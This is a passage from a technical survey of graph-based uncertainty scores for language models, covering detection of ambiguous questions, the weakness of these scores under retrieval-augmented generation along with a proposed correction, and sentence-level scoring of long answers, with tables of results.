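On the vague questions, the models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and three of them never did. The prompt probably contributed, since it required a one-sentence reply with only the answer. Goloburda and colleagues chose not to invite clarification because they wanted to study the uncertainty scores. For Gemma, these scores were lower for vague questions than for wrong answers to clear ones, so a threshold that catches ordinary errors would let many vague questions through.

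A user can sometimes reword a question so that only one answer fits. If the question has to stay open, a contradiction-based graph works better, and it makes sense to set separate thresholds for open and closed questions. These measures don't help when a question is vague but the samples agree, because the matrix again looks as it would if the model knew the answer.

### Using EigV to detect an unclear question

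In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the position paper, use EigV to look for ambiguity. They make small changes to the question and check whether the answers become less stable, instead of sampling more answers to the same question.

The black-box version has 11 fixed rules for editing the question. Some replace a word with a dictionary synonym or expand a contraction. Others add an opening such as "Quick question" or change "who" to "which person". The program samples five answers to the original question and one to each edited question, puts them all in one graph and computes EigV from entailment similarity. A high value suggests that the question is ambiguous.

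The rules are deliberately crude because a language model asked to rephrase an unclear question must first interpret it, and is likely to write that interpretation into the new wording. In a test on questions about images, replacing the small edits with paraphrases from a language model lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637, about what EigV achieves with no edits (0.644). But crude rules can also produce ungrammatical questions, as in one of the paper's examples, where "Who won the game?" becomes "Who prevailed the game?"

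These are the AUROCs for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, averaged over two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about images:

| Model family | Semantic entropy | EigV, original question only | EigV, with edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.641 |
| Llama and InternVL | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.621 |
| Gemma | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.635 |

Ordinary EigV is barely better than chance here, which confirms that spread among answers to one wording is a weak sign of ambiguity. Results with the edits are better but still modest. The best were 0.75 to 0.79, on one of the image sets. On questions that came with a Wikipedia passage, results ranged from only 0.501 for Llama to 0.630 for Qwen, probably because the passage led the model to the same reading however the question was worded.

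The errors show the same weakness as before. On the better image set, the method with Gemma caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly all the misses were questions with an unclear reference, and in many of these the model kept giving the same one or two answers despite the edits. Almost half the false alarms were counting questions, where the model was unsure of the number rather than the meaning.

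Chen and colleagues also show the model up to three rewordings that increased the disagreement, along with the usual answer to each, and ask it for a single answer. For Qwen3-4B on the ambiguous questions with Wikipedia passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 12.2% to 26.5%. Showing the model the same number of extra answers to the original question instead raised it to 20.9%, so more than half of the gain came from extra samples. The method can't discover what the user meant, and it helped more on the clear questions in that set (16.3% to 34.4%), which suggests that it mainly stabilizes answers that would otherwise vary.

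Anyone who tries this should use the same number of answers for every question, because EigV tends to rise with the number of answers. Not every rule applies to every question, so a question could otherwise look more ambiguous just because more rules apply to it.

### Retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If all the samples draw on the same passage, they tend to agree even if the passage is wrong or irrelevant.

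*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) measured this with ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average EigV for Llama 2 7B was 4.25 with no document, 2.28 with a deliberately irrelevant one and 1.17 with one that contained the answer. For Mistral 7B, the average fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either kind of document, so the model appeared as certain with an irrelevant document as with a useful one.

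They set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a system adds a document, assuming that the document is correct and doesn't contradict itself:

1. If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, uncertainty should fall.
2. If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, uncertainty should rise.
3. If the answer changes from one the document contradicts to one it supports, uncertainty should fall.
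4. If the answer changes from one the document supports to one it contradicts, uncertainty should rise.
5. If the answer stays the same and the document is irrelevant, uncertainty should stay about the same.

Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the requirement that wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones. The other three rest on intuition. These are the average scores before and after adding a relevant document, for Llama 2 on PopQA:

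| Axiom | Should | EigV | Ecc | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fall | 4.07 → 1.08 | 0.71 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.02 |
| 2 | rise | 2.76 → 1.91 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.34 → 0.25 |
| 3 | fall | 4.45 → 1.10 | 0.78 → 0.07 | 0.54 → 0.03 |
| 4 | rise | 3.57 → 1.45 | 0.71 → 0.24 | 0.46 → 0.14 |

All three scores fall every time, so they satisfy axioms 1 and 3 and violate 2 and 4. Violating axiom 4 is more serious, because in that case the model has replaced a right answer with a wrong one and appears more certain than before.

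The evidence on axiom 2 is less clear. The falls in the table aren't statistically significant. The falls are significant when an ordinary search system supplies the documents, but those documents may not contradict the wrong answer. This test only compared the answer with a reference to check whether it was wrong. The scores also failed axioms 2 and 4 in a second test, which used an NLI model to compare the answer with the document.

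For axiom 5, EigV, Ecc and Deg rose slightly but significantly with Llama 2 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and didn't change significantly on PopQA. Axiom 5 covers only questions where the answer stayed the same, so the large fall that irrelevant documents caused overall must come from questions where they changed the answer. None of the five axioms covers that case.

### Correcting for the document

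The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty by a factor:

corrected U = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × U

Here E measures whether the answers with and without the document mean the same, R₁ how well the document supports the old answer, and R₂ how well it supports the new one. All three lie between 0 and 1. Soudani and colleagues chose the constants on 300 questions per dataset. The version that worked best measures support with MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, and has k₁ = k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. In the clear-cut cases, the factors are:

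| Situation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Same answer, supported | 0.20 |
| New answer supported, old one not | 0.30 |
| Same answer, not supported | 1.15 |
| Old answer supported, new one not | 1.15 |

With documents from a standard search system, the AUROC of EigV for Llama 2 rose from 63.9 to 73.6 on Natural Questions, from 70.0 to 78.3 on TriviaQA and from 62.4 to 72.2 on PopQA. The AUROC of Ecc rose by 7 to 9 points. The experiment didn't include Deg.

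The correction still leaves axiom 2 mostly unmet. On PopQA, EigV satisfied it in only 25% of relevant cases, up from 7%. EigV fell there from 2.09 to 1.27 on average, and a factor of at most 1.2 can't undo that. The improvement in AUROC probably comes mainly from R₂, so the support score is also worth testing by itself.

Multiplying Deg by a correction factor doesn't work when all the samples are identical, because Deg is then 0 and stays 0 whatever the factor. EigV is never below 1, so the same correction gives 0.20 for a supported answer and 1.15 for an unsupported one. Adding a penalty for lack of support would work better for Deg.

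If the document is wrong, the correction wrongly lowers the uncertainty of an answer that repeats the mistake. The problem extends beyond graph scores. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores on a range of tasks, including some with supplied documents and long answers. They found that the link between the scores and hallucination was often weak and varied widely with the task and the model.

### Long answers

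Suppose a model writes five short biographies of the same person. They agree on the birthplace, the career and the books, but each gives a different year of death. W has only one number for each pair, so it can't show that the biographies disagree about a single fact. In *Luq*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that comparing long texts as wholes gives unexpectedly high similarities for all pairs, which makes the model look certain.

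Their method, LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification), compares sentences instead:

1. Split answer i into sentences.
2. For each sentence, use an NLI model to estimate how strongly another answer, j, supports it.
3. Average over the sentences to get the similarity S_ij.
4. Average S_ij over all the other answers to get the confidence in answer i.
5. Average one minus the confidence over all the answers to get the uncertainty.

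If another biography supports three sentences with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the similarity is their mean, 0.65. Steps 4 and 5 give the average dissimilarity between different answers, which is Deg with the correction for self-pairs. LUQ therefore changes how W is built but barely changes the formula. EigV could also use these sentence-level similarities, after averaging the two orders of each pair.

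Step 2 leaves out the neutral label and divides the entailment probability by the sum of entailment and contradiction. Zhang and colleagues argue that neutral sentences generally don't affect how factual an answer is. But leaving out the neutral label can make an unmentioned claim look supported. With logits of 0 for entailment, 3 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, the ordinary entailment probability is 0.05, while the LUQ value is 0.73. A detail that the model invented in only one biography might get a value like this.

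They tested LUQ on biographies by six language models, using FactScore, a tool that splits a text into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. These are the correlations between uncertainty and the share of correct facts, where −1 would be perfect:

| Model | NumSet | EigV | Deg | Ecc | Word overlap | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.08 | −0.37 | −0.04 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.68 | −0.71 |
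| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.53 | −0.73 | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.85 |
| Yi-34B | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.70 | −0.74 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.21 | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.78 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.20 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.72 |

LUQ did better than every graph score on every model. Its formula is very close to Deg's, so the difference must come mostly from how similarity between answers was measured, although LUQ also used a newer NLI model. Word overlap beat EigV on four of the six models, which also suggests that whole-text entailment was the weak point.

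These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. Even then, LUQ worked least well on the most accurate model, GPT-4, whose uncertainty scores were mostly low and close together. GPT-4 also declined to answer about 13% of the questions, which removed some cases that a score could have flagged.

Two variants of LUQ did even better. LUQ-Atomic has a language model split each answer into single facts, and LUQ-Pair compares each sentence of one answer with every sentence of another and keeps the best match. For ten answers of ten sentences each, an ordinary entailment graph needs 90 comparisons, LUQ needs 900, and LUQ-Pair needs 9,000.

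Averaging support over sentences can also hide an error. If nine sentences have a support of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.05, the average is 0.86, which looks safe. The individual values are more useful because they show which sentence to check.

In a newer comparison, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) take this approach, scoring each sentence or claim separately and then combining the results. They found that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences, which often contain several facts. They also tested more complicated methods, including one that turns each claim into a question and samples new answers to it. Another builds a graph that links each claim to the answers that entail it, then measures how central the claim is. Neither consistently beat simply averaging how strongly the other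 answers entail the claim, which is essentially the claim's degree in that graph.

It makes sense to split a long answer into claims, score each claim against the other samples, and remove or check those with little support. Bouchard and colleagues found that filtering claims this way was highly effective at making long answers more factual. With ten claims and nine other samples, scoring one answer takes only 90 comparisons, far fewer than scoring all the answers. But a false claim that appears in every sample will still get full support.
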